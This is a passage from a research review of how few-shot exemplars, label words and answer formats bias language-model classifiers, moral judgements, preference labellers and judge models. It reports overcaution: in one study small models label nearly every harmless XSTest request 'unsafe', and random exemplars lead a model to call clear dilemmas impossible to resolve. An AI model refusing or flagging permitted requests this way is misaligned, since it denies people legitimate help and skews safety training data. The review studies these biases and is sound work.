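A model can favour one label word before it has seen any exemplar. Zhou and colleagues measured this in Llama-2 7B by adding up how strongly its feed-forward layers promote each word regardless of the input. The layers promoted "positive" more than "negative", and "good" more than "bad" by a wider margin, but they promoted "disappointed" more than "satisfied". When the model classified film reviews without exemplars, its answers were skewed towards the same words. For multiple-choice questions, Zhou and colleagues found a preference for the letter "A" and, separately, an attention head that favoured the first option. Both would affect a labeller that has to choose between responses A and B.

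The meaning of a label word also matters. Gao and Gao ran prompts with natural labels, such as "animal" for sentences about animals, and then with the labels swapped throughout. They compared the results to separate the influence of the exemplars from that of the words' meanings, and found the two about equally strong in all three models. A developer whose policy uses "unsafe" in an unusual sense would have to overcome the word's ordinary meaning with a few exemplars.

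### Label collapse

Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, studied cases where such biases are so strong that a model gives the same label whatever the input, which they call label collapse. They tested five models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B-Base generate text from left to right, while LLaDA-Base, LLaDA-Instruct and iLLaDA-Base are diffusion models, which start from blanks and fill them in over several steps. Guo and Yuan used 20 pairs of label words and up to 30 exemplars, which they alternated between the labels, grouped by label, arranged in blocks of up to three, or shuffled. Each condition (a model, a word pair, an arrangement and a number of exemplars) had 200 queries, half from each class.

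The results varied enormously with the words. With eight exemplars, four for each label in alternation, the models gave the first word of each pair this often:

| Label words | LLaDA-Base | iLLaDA-Base | LLaDA-Instruct | Llama-3 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe / unsafe | 35% | 0% | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| clean / toxic | 100% | 43% | 100% | 61% | 46% |
| positive / negative | 89% | 50% | 90% | 91% | 88% |
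| strong / weak | 49% | 48% | 47% | 59% | 48% |
| circle / square | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The requests that the models labelled "safe" or "unsafe" came from XSTest, which tests for exaggerated caution. With four or more exemplars, Qwen3.5 answered "safe" at most 3% of the time in each of its 24 conditions, and iLLaDA never answered "safe" in any of its 51. Llama-3 was strongly biased towards "unsafe" at first, but the bias gradually weakened as the number of exemplars grew.

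The bias seems to come from the words "safe" and "unsafe" rather than from the difficulty of XSTest, whose harmless requests can look harmful. Qwen3.5 and iLLaDA both gave fairly balanced answers to safety prompts when the words were "clean" and "toxic". In a follow-up with "moral" and "immoral", also on XSTest prompts, four of the five models collapsed towards "immoral". The exception was iLLaDA, with an accuracy of 82%.

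To trace the source, Guo and Yuan measured the log-odds of the first word of each pair against the second, which they call separation. It is positive when the model favours the first word, such as "safe". In 33 of 45 cases, the word the model favoured without any exemplars was the one it later collapsed to, compared with about half expected by chance. The model favoured the word more common in ordinary text in only 7 of 14 cases, which does not support Zhao and colleagues' suggestion that models favour words that are frequent in their training text.

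The remaining cases show that exemplars can create a bias of their own. Without exemplars, iLLaDA leaned towards "safe", but with four or more it called everything unsafe. Both LLaDA models initially preferred "moral" but collapsed towards "immoral".

No ordering of the exemplars corrected Qwen3.5 or iLLaDA when the labels were "safe" and "unsafe". Where the preference for one label was weaker, order could determine which label the models chose. With "ancient" and "modern" as labels for film reviews, three models answered "ancient" at least 93% of the time when the labels alternated, and all five answered "modern" at least 83% of the time when the exemplars were grouped by label. iLLaDA answered "clean" 43% of the time with alternating labels and 1% with grouped ones. Because iLLaDA's attention is bidirectional, causal attention cannot be the only reason that order matters.

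Some shifts ran against the familiar biases. An alternating prompt with an odd number of exemplars has one extra exemplar for the first word and ends on it, so both majority-label bias and recency bias predict more answers with that word. Llama-3 did the opposite with "true" and "false". With ten or more exemplars, it answered "true" 79 to 91% of the time when the number of exemplars was even and 28 to 44% when it was odd. The overactive brakes Gao and Gao describe could cause this, but Guo and Yuan did not look for them and left the pattern unexplained.

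The evidence from inside the models is correlational. In Llama-3, the gap between the two label words stayed near zero through the intermediate layers and appeared only in the last few. This shows where the bias appears but not what causes it. The models were also small and had to answer in a single word, so the collapse rates may not hold for a large model that reasons before it labels.

Even so, the study shows that balanced exemplars do not guarantee balanced verdicts. The eight exemplars used for the table had four of each label, and Qwen3.5 still classified every request as unsafe.

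Accuracy can also hide the failure. A model that always answers "unsafe" scores 50% on a test set that is half safe, the same as a model that guesses, so a developer might blame the difficulty of the task. On a test set in which 90% of the requests are unsafe, it scores 90%. Used as a labeller, it would mark every harmless request as harmful. Milder forms of this insensitivity to the question seem to be common in small models. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, tested models with up to 4 billion parameters and found that the wording of the prompt around a question typically affected the output scores more than the question did.

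Separation shows whether the log-odds differ between requests or sit far to one side for all of them, which accuracy alone does not show. A collapsed model may still distinguish between requests. When Guo and Yuan subtracted the average separation in 45 collapsed conditions, accuracy recovered in 36. They also used separation as a warning sign of collapse. The model's written answers had collapsed in 92.5% of the conditions where separation was above 3 or below −3, and this rule caught 84.7% of all collapses.

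## Experiments on moral and value judgements

Guo and Yuan could recognise a collapsed model because they knew that half of the requests were safe. Questions of value often have no known correct answer, so if a model advises a woman to keep her brother's affair secret, researchers cannot check the advice against an answer key to see whether the prompt distorted it. They can still measure how answers change between prompts. However, most studies of moral judgement that do this vary the wording or the order of the answer options and use no exemplars, so their results are only indirect evidence about exemplars.

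### Exemplars that favour one value

The closest test is *Right vs. Right* (Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2024), which used two language models to write 1,730 dilemmas. Each is a conflict between two defensible values: truth and loyalty, individual and community, short term and long term, or justice and mercy. In one, a woman whose brother has been unfaithful can urge him to confess, which favours truth, or keep quiet, which favours loyalty. Yuan and colleagues put the dilemmas to 20 models without guidance, then asked again with a prompt that favoured the value the model had not chosen.

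They conveyed this preference in two ways. One prompt stated it outright, for instance that truth is more important than loyalty. The other gave one, five or ten exemplars from a range of domains, in which the person's action always favoured the same value, and told the model to follow the preference they showed. The models switched their choice this often:

| Model | Priority stated | One exemplar | Best result with exemplars |
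|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.1% | 13.6% | 44.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 77.8% | 11.7% | 42.7% |
| GPT-4o | 71.0% | 19.5% | 40.0% |

Going from one exemplar to five helped most models, but going from five to ten did not reliably help. Qwen2-72B, for example, switched less often with ten exemplars (18.7%) than with five (28.3%).

These switches are mostly intended steering. Yuan and colleagues instructed the model to adopt the exemplars' preference, so a switch was a success, and the gap between 83.1% and 44.1% is failed steering. To find distortion, they would have had to compare different sets of exemplars that favour the same value, or the same set in different orders. Majority-label bias in its usual form could not arise, because the exemplars described each action in words, without the labels "Action A" and "Action B" that the model had to use in its answer.

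Some switches may not reflect the exemplars' preference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the same answer to all four neutral versions of a question on 82.7% of dilemmas. On the other 17.3%, a change of wording or option order was enough to change its choice. Because any change of choice counted as a switch to the favoured value, ordinary instability could account for part of the 13.6% switch rate with one exemplar.

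Few-shot examples can also convey a preference that nobody intended. In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 5, 20 or 40 past choices by an invented user. The user always picked the option that paired a particular value with a superficial feature, such as avoiding harm in formal language over pursuing justice in informal language. The models then had to predict the user's choice when the pairing was swapped, with harm avoidance in informal language and justice in formal language. They followed the value in only 30% of cases on average, and all nine did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Explicitly instructing them to go by the value raised the rate somewhat, but it stayed below chance.

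Neither prediction is strictly wrong, because the past choices fit both explanations equally well. The models were also predicting someone else's preference, which is different from giving a moral verdict. Still, the result shows that a chance feature of the exemplars can easily outweigh the principle behind them. In the invented prompt about the grandmother's email account, both safe exemplars concern household objects and both unsafe ones concern someone close to the user. A labeller that relied on this pattern would mark the new request as unsafe because it mentions a relative. Reordering the exemplars would not prevent this error, and the labels are already balanced.

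Exemplars probably also move moral verdicts less when the case is clear-cut. *ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani et al., 2026) compared prompts on ETHICS, where a model has to judge brief everyday scenarios as acceptable or unacceptable. Claude Sonnet 4 was about 94% accurate both with five exemplars and with none. Most of the scenarios are probably easy, so a moderate bias from the exemplars would flip few verdicts.

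Thomas and colleagues also used Scruples, a collection of real disputes from Reddit in which the model decides who is at fault. The best combination of model and prompt reached only 66% on it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly without exemplars but reached 60% with exemplars and brief reasoning. A test of majority-label bias would be more informative on disputes like these than on ETHICS.

Moral judgement might also have its own order effects. *Think Before You Lie* (2026), a study of how reasoning affects models' honesty, notes that people tend to judge a bad deed less harshly after hearing about a worse one. If models do the same, a horrific example marked "unsafe" could make a borderline request look safer, the opposite of what recency bias predicts. The study lists dilemmas shown as few-shot examples among the things it did not test. Experiments on label balance, such as *Your Judge Inherits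 Your Prompt* (2026), deal instead with harmlessness labels or the leniency of judges.

### Answer words and option order

Many safety evaluations ask for a yes or a no. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) examines what influences such an answer besides the model's opinion, which Huang calls its stance. Someone who approves of an action should answer "yes" to "Do you approve?" and "no" to "Do you oppose?". Over many such pairs, a consistent respondent says "yes" exactly half the time. Models often give the same answer to both questions. They may favour the word itself, the position where it appears, or the act of affirming, which Huang calls verdict attachment.

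Huang separated these causes by varying one thing at a time. Each question asked about either approval or opposition, with either "yes" or "no" printed first. Reversing the printed order reverses a pull towards a position but not a pull towards a word. To detect verdict attachment, Huang replaced the words with neutral labels such as A and B and varied which letter stood for the affirmative answer. The experiment ran 1.35 million trials without exemplars, covering 20 dilemmas and ten recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models with various reasoning settings.

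Scores range from −1, where a model always answers "no", to 1, where it always answers "yes". Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.91 when "yes" came first, so it answered "yes" to about 5% of the questions. The word "yes" itself contributed −0.70 to this score and its position contributed −0.21. Verdict attachment was close to zero.

GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning showed the opposite pattern. It scored −0.08 on the same questions and would have passed an ordinary check for yes-no bias. With neutral labels, though, it had a verdict attachment of 0.42, equivalent to affirming 71% of the time. Answering "yes" to a yes-no question always means affirming, so a bias against the word can presumably hide a bias towards affirming. If a labeller has this attachment, a developer who asks whether a text violates a policy could get more texts labelled as violations than one who asks whether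 it complies.

Huang also measured each model's stance without a yes-no question, by having it rate the two courses of action on numerical scales. The model's yes-no answers could then be described with two further numbers:

$$p_{\pm}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta\pm m)/s}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the stance, $m$ is the push from the format, and $p$ is the probability that the model endorses the action. The value of $s$ is small for a model that commits firmly even when its stance is weak. The format adds $m/s$ to the log-odds in one version of the question and subtracts it in the other, as the plus and minus signs show. Zhao and colleagues found the same kind of shift with exemplars.

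Like that shift, a format bias can go unnoticed on clear-cut dilemmas and decide the answer on borderline ones. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that the models' judgements were unstable mainly in borderline cases. Superficial edits had little effect, but changing the point of view, or asking for the explanation before the verdict, altered whom the models blamed.

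Reasoning before the answer reduced some of the biases in Huang's experiment. It moved Claude Sonnet 4.5's total score closer to zero by 0.70. GPT-5.6-Luna's total score barely changed, although its verdict attachment fell from 0.42 to 0.22. A developer who looked only at the total score would have missed this improvement.

Letting the models answer in their own words avoided the problem more fully. They chose one course of action in 97.5% of 23,035 free-text answers, and two other models that read those answers agreed on which decision had been made 99.3% of the time. The decisions also correlated well with the numerical ratings (median 0.87). The content of few-shot examples could still influence a free-text answer, which Huang's experiment did not address.

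### Changes that should affect the verdict

A changed verdict is not always a fault, because the details that changed may be morally relevant. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) added such details to dilemmas in which the model can follow or break a moral rule. In one dilemma, killing a gang's leader is the only way to save its hostages. The researchers made the benefit of breaking the rule explicit, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with the user's family. They asked 22 models about 302 dilemmas with up to three such variations each. To keep format effects out of the comparison, they averaged over three forms of the question, both option orders and ten repetitions.

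Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that firmly kept to the rule in the original version shifted about as much as the others. Sauter and Schirmer did not test irrelevant additions of similar length, so some of the shift may come from the extra text itself.

They then asked 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas. A close relationship (12.2 points) and vivid suffering (10.5 points) swayed people most. An explicit benefit swayed them least (8.3 points), but it had the largest average effect on the models.

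Models that agreed with people on the original dilemmas did not always agree with them on what should change the verdict. GPT-4o mini took the same side as the human majority, or was undecided where people were, on 65% of the dilemmas. OpenHermes-2.5, an older 7-billion-parameter model, did so on only 35%, but its shifts in judgement were closer to the human ones for explicit benefits (a correlation of 0.52 against 0.40) and for suffering (0.61 against 0.50). These correlations are rough because there were only 20 dilemmas, but they suggest that a developer who checks a labeller against human verdicts on one version of each case learns little about how it will judge another version.

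### Stable averages and unstable verdicts

Other researchers have found that models' moral judgements are stable. Lee, Lee and Cho (2024), in *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, gave seven models two psychological questionnaires about values and had them answer as 200 invented people of different ages, religions, countries and occupations. Across these people, about 60% of the answers to a question were the same one of six options. When the models played two new sets of 200 people, their answers correlated above 0.99 with those from the first set. Lee and colleagues call this stability "value inertia".

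Inertia was strongest for harm and fairness, where around 90% of answers fell on two neighbouring options. For loyalty, authority and purity, the share was between 62% and 68%. This is encouraging for safety labels, since a model's aversion to harm seems hard to change with a short description of a person. Lee and colleagues caution that few-shot examples or long conversations, which they did not test, might have a stronger effect.

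They also repeated one questionnaire with the items in random order and report a correlation of 0.77 with the original results. The five published scores look less stable, correlating at only about 0.49 between the two runs, so the 0.77 presumably comes from more detailed data. Harm fell from 0.60 to 0.14, authority rose from −0.54 to −0.08, and fairness changed sign, from −0.29 to 0.04. With the items reordered, the models still showed a general preference for avoiding harm, but it was much weaker.

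Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found that individual choices were much less stable. They gave five models, including GPT-5.2, pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was morally worse. The descriptions covered seven kinds of violation, such as physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty, at six levels of severity. If a model weighs these values against one another, its choices should form a ranking, so that if it judges A worse than B and B worse than C, it also judges A worse than C.

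Reversing the order within each pair changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one case, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven violations in the original order and the second least serious in the reverse order. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent model, giving the same result in both orders at three of the six levels.

The instability disappeared when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all levels and both orders. Four of the five models then produced nearly identical, sensible rankings, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from the 12 separate sets of choices. Wasson and colleagues read the choices from the probabilities of the first token, without letting the models reason, so models that reason first might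 do better.

Averaging may explain why value profiles look stable even though single verdicts are not. Lee and colleagues average their scores over many questions and invented people, so errors in opposite directions cancel. But a reward model learns from individual preferences. A dataset's labels could reflect a reasonable view of harm and disloyalty on average, even if many of them depend on which response came first.

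### Consistency without validity

If a dilemma has a right answer and changing the order of the options reverses the verdict, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong. A reversal rate of $f$ therefore implies an error rate of at least $f/2$ across the two orders. A low reversal rate doesn't rule out a high error rate, because a model that always gives the same wrong verdict in both orders has a reversal rate of zero, as does a model that marks every request as unsafe.

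De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet show in *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) that training can improve consistency without improving judgement. They trained a small version of Google's Gemma 4 on 156 dilemmas from four classic novels. The model wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from an assigned ethical viewpoint, compared them in pairs, and received a reward for the ones it judged best.

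On ambiguous dilemmas from another source, 14.3% of verdicts reversed with the order of the options before training, and 6.6% did afterwards. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues then tested whether the judgements had improved in other ways. One test presented everyday conflicts from both sides. The share of cases in which the model agreed with whoever was telling the story practically didn't change, at 45.3% before training and 44.0% after. The trained model accepted the assumptions in a user's question slightly more often than the untrained one (7.5% compared with 5.2%). On fables, where the model has to pick the correct moral from five options, accuracy fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

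The greater consistency did not extend even to a related task. When the trained model compared two arguments written by people, its preference depended on their order in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training. The experiment used one small model and trained each version only once, although two variants of the training gave the same overall pattern.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also gave the untrained model four exemplars instead of training it. They chose the exemplars either at random from the same kind of material or deliberately, to demonstrate independent judgement and steadiness under rephrasing:

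| Measure | No exemplars | Four random | Four targeted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversals on ambiguous dilemmas | 14.3% | 4.3% | 2.1% | 6.6% |
| Reversals on clear dilemmas | 1.2% | 4.4% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 48.8% | 26.8% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's assumptions | 5.2% | 81.4% | 29.0% | 7.5% |

The targeted exemplars lowered the model's agreement with storytellers, as intended. The effects of the random exemplars are harder to justify, since nobody selected them to make the model accept a user's assumptions. The random exemplars also led the model to declare 103 of 587 clear dilemmas impossible to resolve, compared with 5 without exemplars. Some of the drop in reversals on ambiguous dilemmas could have the same cause, because declining to choose in both orders does not count as a reversal.

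This is the most striking effect of exemplars on value judgements in any of these experiments, but its size is uncertain. For the last row of the table, the trained model scored its own replies and the untrained model scored all the others. The untrained model was lenient. It judged that 5.2% of the replies without exemplars accepted the user's assumptions, while a larger model put the figure at 54.3%. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues did not have the larger model score the replies with exemplars. They also compared exemplars with none, but did not vary the order or label balance of a fixed set, so the cause could be the exemplars' content, style or labels.

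Even so, a developer who tested only for reversals on ambiguous dilemmas would have thought the random exemplars were an improvement. The exemplars cut the reversal rate by more than two thirds, which was more than training did, but the model also became far more willing to accept the user's assumptions.

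## Tests of models that label preferences and grade answers

Developers often give few-shot examples to models that label preferences and to judge models, which accept, reject or score a single answer. Researchers can compare the output of both kinds of model with human choices, but very few have changed the examples while keeping everything else the same.

### How Constitutional AI labelled harmlessness

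Bai and colleagues trained an assistant to be harmless without any human labels of harm. The assistant wrote two responses to each of 182,831 prompts meant to draw out harmful behaviour, and a second model, the feedback model, chose between them.

The feedback model's prompt began with few-shot examples of the labelling task, followed by the new conversation, a principle, two responses marked (A) and (B), and the words "The answer is:". A principle is a short statement of the standard to apply, such as choosing the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each label. They also drew the examples' principles at random, but wrote the examples' conversations and responses in advance. The stated standard therefore varied from label to label, while the examples' answers presumably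 stayed the same.

Instead of the winning letter, they stored the rescaled probability of A, $t$, as a soft label.

In a second version, the feedback model reasoned step by step before it answered. The reasoning usually stated which response was better, so the probabilities came out close to 0 or 1, far more confident than the model's accuracy justified. Bai and colleagues therefore clamped these labels, raising anything below 40% to 40% and lowering anything above 60% to 60%:

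$$t_{\text{clamped}}=\min(0.6,\ \max(0.4,\ t))$$

Clamping changes how much of a bias gets into the data. Suppose the exemplars add 0.8 to the log-odds of A on every pair, the same invented push that flipped the verdict on the grandmother's email account. The stored value for A would change like this:

| Stored label | B clearly better (log-odds −4) | Borderline (log-odds −0.41) |
|---|---|---|
| Winner only (hard label) | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1 |
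| Soft label | 0.02 → 0.04 | 0.40 → 0.60 |
| Clamped label | 0.40 → 0.40 | 0.40 → 0.60 |

Clamping labels to between 0.40 and 0.60 hides the few-shot examples' effect on clear pairs, which soft labels would show. When a model that reasons before answering reverses a confident verdict, the clamped label still favours the wrong response, but it does less damage because it moves only from 0.40 to 0.60 instead of from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

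Bai and colleagues tested the effects of some of their choices. They measured labelling accuracy on 438 pairs of responses, after deciding which response in each pair was better. Having the models reason before labelling significantly improved the larger models' accuracy, and averaging over five samples of reasoning improved it slightly more. The soft labels were also reasonably well calibrated, meaning that responses given an 80% chance of being better were better about 80% of the time. Crowdworkers then compared the finished assistants, and the one trained on labels produced with reasoning seemed slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

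Bai and colleagues describe the benefits of soft labels, clamping and multiple principles as qualitative and give no figures for them. They judged that soft labels did much better than hard ones, that clamping probabilities to 20–80% helped slightly, and that clamping them to 40–60% helped more. Drawing from 16 principles seemed to make the reward model more robust than using one principle throughout.

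The paper reports no comparison of exemplars. It prints six exemplars with reasoning, whose answers are B, B, A, B, A and B. Four of the six are B, including the last, so majority-label bias and recency bias would both push towards B. It is unknown whether they did, and the reasoning may have weakened their effect.

Even a strong preference for B would have added errors without making the labels stricter or more lenient overall, as long as the responses were ordered at random. Both responses came from the same assistant, so the bias would have helped the more harmful one as often as the safer one. The exemplars' content could bias the labels more systematically. If the preferred response in every exemplar lectured the user, the labeller might start to prefer lectures, whether they appeared as A or B.

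### Google's comparison of labelling prompts

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a comparison of reinforcement learning from AI feedback and from human feedback, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) tested how few-shot examples affect a preference labeller. They had PaLM 2 Large, a Google model, choose between two summaries of a Reddit post or two replies in a conversation, and counted how often it agreed with a human's choice. Each task had 3,000 to 4,000 pairs. A "base" prompt asked only which response was better (or, for harmlessness, which was more harmful), and a "detailed" prompt resembled the instructions that human raters get. Lee and colleagues chose the examples by hand to cover a range of topics.

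| Prompt | Exemplars | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Base | 1 | 76.0% | 67.1% | 71.7% |
| Base | 2 | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Base, reasoning first | 0 | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Detailed | 0 | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed | 1 | 76.2% | 67.6% | 71.5% |
| Detailed | 2 | 76.3% | 67.3% | 71.6% |
| Detailed | 8 | 69.8% | – | – |
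| Detailed, reasoning first | 0 | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, reasoning first | 1 | 77.4% | 67.4% | 69.9% |
| Detailed, reasoning first | 2 | 76.8% | 67.4% | 69.2% |

With the base prompt, two exemplars raised agreement on harmlessness by 2.7 percentage points and lowered it slightly on the other two tasks. With this many pairs, chance alone could move each figure by about 1.5 points in either direction, so most of the differences in the table are too small to interpret. The exceptions are the gain on harmlessness and the drop on summaries from 77.4% to 69.8% with eight exemplars. Lee and colleagues checked that all the prompts fitted within the model's input limit, so truncation did not cause the drop.

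The researchers suspected that they might have picked poor exemplars, so they ran the base prompt on summaries ten times, each time with one randomly chosen exemplar. The best of the ten trials reached 76.1%, the same as with no exemplar, so a single unlucky choice does not explain why exemplars failed to help. They reported only this best result and not the spread across the trials, which would have directly measured how much the choice of exemplar matters to a preference labeller.

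Exemplars helped only with harmlessness. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model already understood the other two tasks, so exemplars could only distract it. The wording of the harmlessness prompt may be another reason. The instruction is to choose the *most harmful* response, but the prompt ends with "Preferred Response=", which could easily lead a model to pick the less harmful one. The two exemplars resolve this contradiction because the answer in both is the more harmful response. If the prompt without exemplars had the same wording, part of the gain may have come from clearing up a confusing instruction rather than from conveying a standard of harm.

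### Showing each pair in both orders

Lee and colleagues also found position bias in prompts that contained no exemplars. They showed the model each pair of summaries twice, with the order reversed the second time, and counted how often it chose the same position both times. PaLM 2 Large did so on 18% of pairs, the Small version on 21% and the Extra-Small version on 56%. When Large chose the same position twice, it was the first position 94% of the time, whereas for Small and Extra-Small it was the second position 91% and 99% of the time. A manual correction for one model's bias could therefore make the bias worse if applied to another model.

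Their remedy was to label every pair in both orders and average the two probabilities. Suppose one response deserves log-odds of $d$ on its content, and the model adds a push of $b$ towards whatever comes first. If $\sigma$ stands for the conversion from log-odds to probability, the averaged probability for that response is

$$\bar p=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\sigma(d+b)+\sigma(d-b)\right]$$

This average is above one half exactly when $d$ is positive, however large $b$ is, so a constant bias cannot change the winner, but it does move the label closer to one half. With $d=1$ and $b=2$, the average is 0.61, compared with 0.73 for a model without the bias.

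The same calculation applies to exemplars. In Lee and colleagues' prompts, majority-label bias and recency bias would make the model favour the answer "1" or "2". If the exemplars stay fixed and only the two new responses swap places, these biases favour one response in the first order and the other in the second. The agreement rates in the table should therefore be largely free of these biases, and the drop with eight exemplars probably has another cause, such as the content of the exemplars or the length of the prompt.

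Swapping the order of the two responses and averaging the results does not remove all bias. A labeller's position bias may differ between the two orders, in which case it cancels only partly. Averaging also does not remove any preference the exemplars create for a certain kind of response, such as a longer or more cautious one, because that preference applies in either position.

### Equal agreement, different errors

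An agreement rate measures how often a labeller errs, but not in which direction. Suppose people prefer the more cautious response in 500 of 1,000 pairs, and a labeller agrees with them on 72%. If its 280 errors are split evenly between too much and too little caution, it also chooses the cautious response 500 times. If 260 errors are towards caution and 20 away from it, it chooses the cautious response 740 times. The second labeller would produce much more cautious training data at the same agreement rate. The rise from 69.4% to 72.1% on harmlessness is compatible with either pattern.

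A judge that answers yes or no makes this easier to study, because its acceptance rate shows how lenient it is. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi measured that rate in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*. One model answered questions about video clips, and a second, Llama-3.1-8B, saw only text and compared each answer with a reference answer. The judge accepted an answer if it gave "Yes" a higher probability than "No".

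The judge's prompt contained four exemplars, each with a question, a reference answer, a model's answer and a verdict. Ahmad and colleagues used one set with three accepting verdicts, one with three rejecting verdicts, and two with two of each. They drew all the sets from NExT-QA, a dataset whose reference answers often run to several words, and reused them on MSVD-QA, where most reference answers are single words.

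The model that answered the questions also received the exemplars, which could have confounded the comparison. But on a sample of 200 questions from each dataset, its answers were identical under every prompt, so only the judge's verdicts could change. Two people labelled the same answers without knowing the judge's verdicts. They agreed on about 85%, and Claude Opus 4.7 decided the labels for the rest.

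| Dataset | Accepting exemplars | Judge accepted | People accepted | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 56.5% | 33 | 30 |
| NExT-QA | 2 of 4 (first set) | 55.5% | 56.5% | 40 | 42 |
| NExT-QA | 2 of 4 (second set) | 55.0% | 56.5% | 33 | 36 |
| NExT-QA | 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 56.5% | 66 | 7 |
| MSVD-QA | 1 of 4 | 64.0% | 63.5% | 31 | 30 |
| MSVD-QA | 2 of 4 (first set) | 61.5% | 63.5% | 35 | 39 |
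| MSVD-QA | 2 of 4 (second set) | 66.0% | 63.5% | 32 | 27 |
| MSVD-QA | 3 of 4 | 83.0% | 63.5% | 52 | 13 |

When the prompt included three examples of accepted answers, the judge's acceptance rate was 29.5 percentage points above the human rate on NExT-QA and 19.5 points above it on MSVD-QA. With three examples of rejected answers, its acceptance rate stayed within 1.5 points of the human rate.

An agreement rate would not have shown this. On NExT-QA, the judge with three accepting exemplars made 73 errors, so it agreed with people on 63.5% of answers. With the first balanced set it made 82 errors and agreed on 59%. A developer who chose between these two prompts by agreement rate would have picked the three accepting exemplars, with which the judge accepted 86% of answers.

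### How far the one-sided result can be trusted

Ahmad and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the judge's existing lean towards "yes", which accepting exemplars would strengthen and rejecting ones would first have to overcome. They did not record the log-odds that would test this, and their table gives it little support. With balanced exemplars, the judge accepted slightly fewer NExT-QA answers than people did. On MSVD-QA, it accepted fewer than people did with one balanced set and more with the other. A judge with no visible lean should have changed some borderline acceptances to rejections when most of its exemplars were rejections.

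Something particular to the three-accept set could also explain the jump, because each skewed balance had only one set. That set had more questions about the timing of events and fewer about causes than the others. Ahmad and colleagues argue that this mix can't explain a jump of 20 to 30 points, since acceptance rates differed by only about 9 points between question types. But they measured that difference on the questions the judge graded, and the exemplars' own question types could have a larger effect. They also kept the order within each set fixed, so a set with three accepting exemplars was more likely to end on one, and recency bias may have contributed.

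In a smaller experiment with a single exemplar, acceptance over the full test sets was also higher on average after an accepting exemplar than after a rejecting one, at 61.0% against 55.9% on NExT-QA and 78.4% against 71.0% on MSVD-QA. However, each average covers only two exemplars, and the two rejecting ones differed from each other by 5.7 points on NExT-QA and 12.0 on MSVD-QA, more than the gaps between the averages. Across all five exemplars, acceptance on NExT-QA ranged from 53.1% to 71.2%. In these runs the exemplar could change the answers as well as the verdicts.

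The evidence that label balance can greatly change how lenient a judge is seems strong, because the errors on both datasets were large and one-sided. The claim that rejecting exemplars have no such effect rests on one set. The judge was also small, and it compared answers about videos with a reference answer, which a moderation model doesn't have when it decides whether a request is harmful.

Ahmad and colleagues point out that developers usually pick good answers as examples, so having too many accepting examples is probably the more common mistake. This would make a safety classifier let harmful texts through. But examples don't always make models more lenient, as the collapses towards "unsafe" in Guo and Yuan's experiment showed.

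### Exemplars with scores

Many judges give a score instead of a yes or no. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) begin *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* with a problem from their own work. When they were grading a financial advice assistant from 1 to 5, adding one example of a 4-point response shifted the scores of unrelated responses. They give no figures for this shift, so its size is unknown.

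They gave five judges a scored reference answer, which is similar to a few-shot example, to the same question as the response being graded. When the reference had a score from 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen3 models tended to give the response a similar score. A reference with the full score of 5 did not have this effect, and it brought the judges' scores closest to human scores.

With the full-score reference, GPT-4o gave a different score on about 46% of responses in each of two datasets, compared with about 24% when Li and colleagues only listed the scoring levels from highest to lowest. Since accuracy improved, many of those changes must have been corrections. The rate of change does not by itself measure distortion here, because a reference answer contains information about what a good response looks like.

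A judge's prompt can also include old scores by accident. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examines evaluations that leave an earlier score visible, for example as a tag on a revised draft, and concludes that such scores make the new judgement less independent.

Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, deliberately used scored examples with a much newer judge, GPT-5.4. Their test set, RewardBench 2, has four responses to each request, one of which is known to be the best. The judge scored each response from 1 to 10 and was counted as correct only if the best response scored higher than the other three. For each request, Lail and Markham picked another request at random and showed the judge one of its responses, with a score that GPT-5.4 had given it. They also tried replacing the example with one sentence on what to look for,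 such as whether the response "appropriately refuses harmful requests".

| Addition to the prompt | All categories | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.7% | 87.3% |
| Scored good response | 72.4% | 87.7% |
| Scored bad response | 73.8% | 89.9% |
| Scored response from another category | 72.4% | 89.1% |
| One-sentence criterion | 74.7% | 90.6% |

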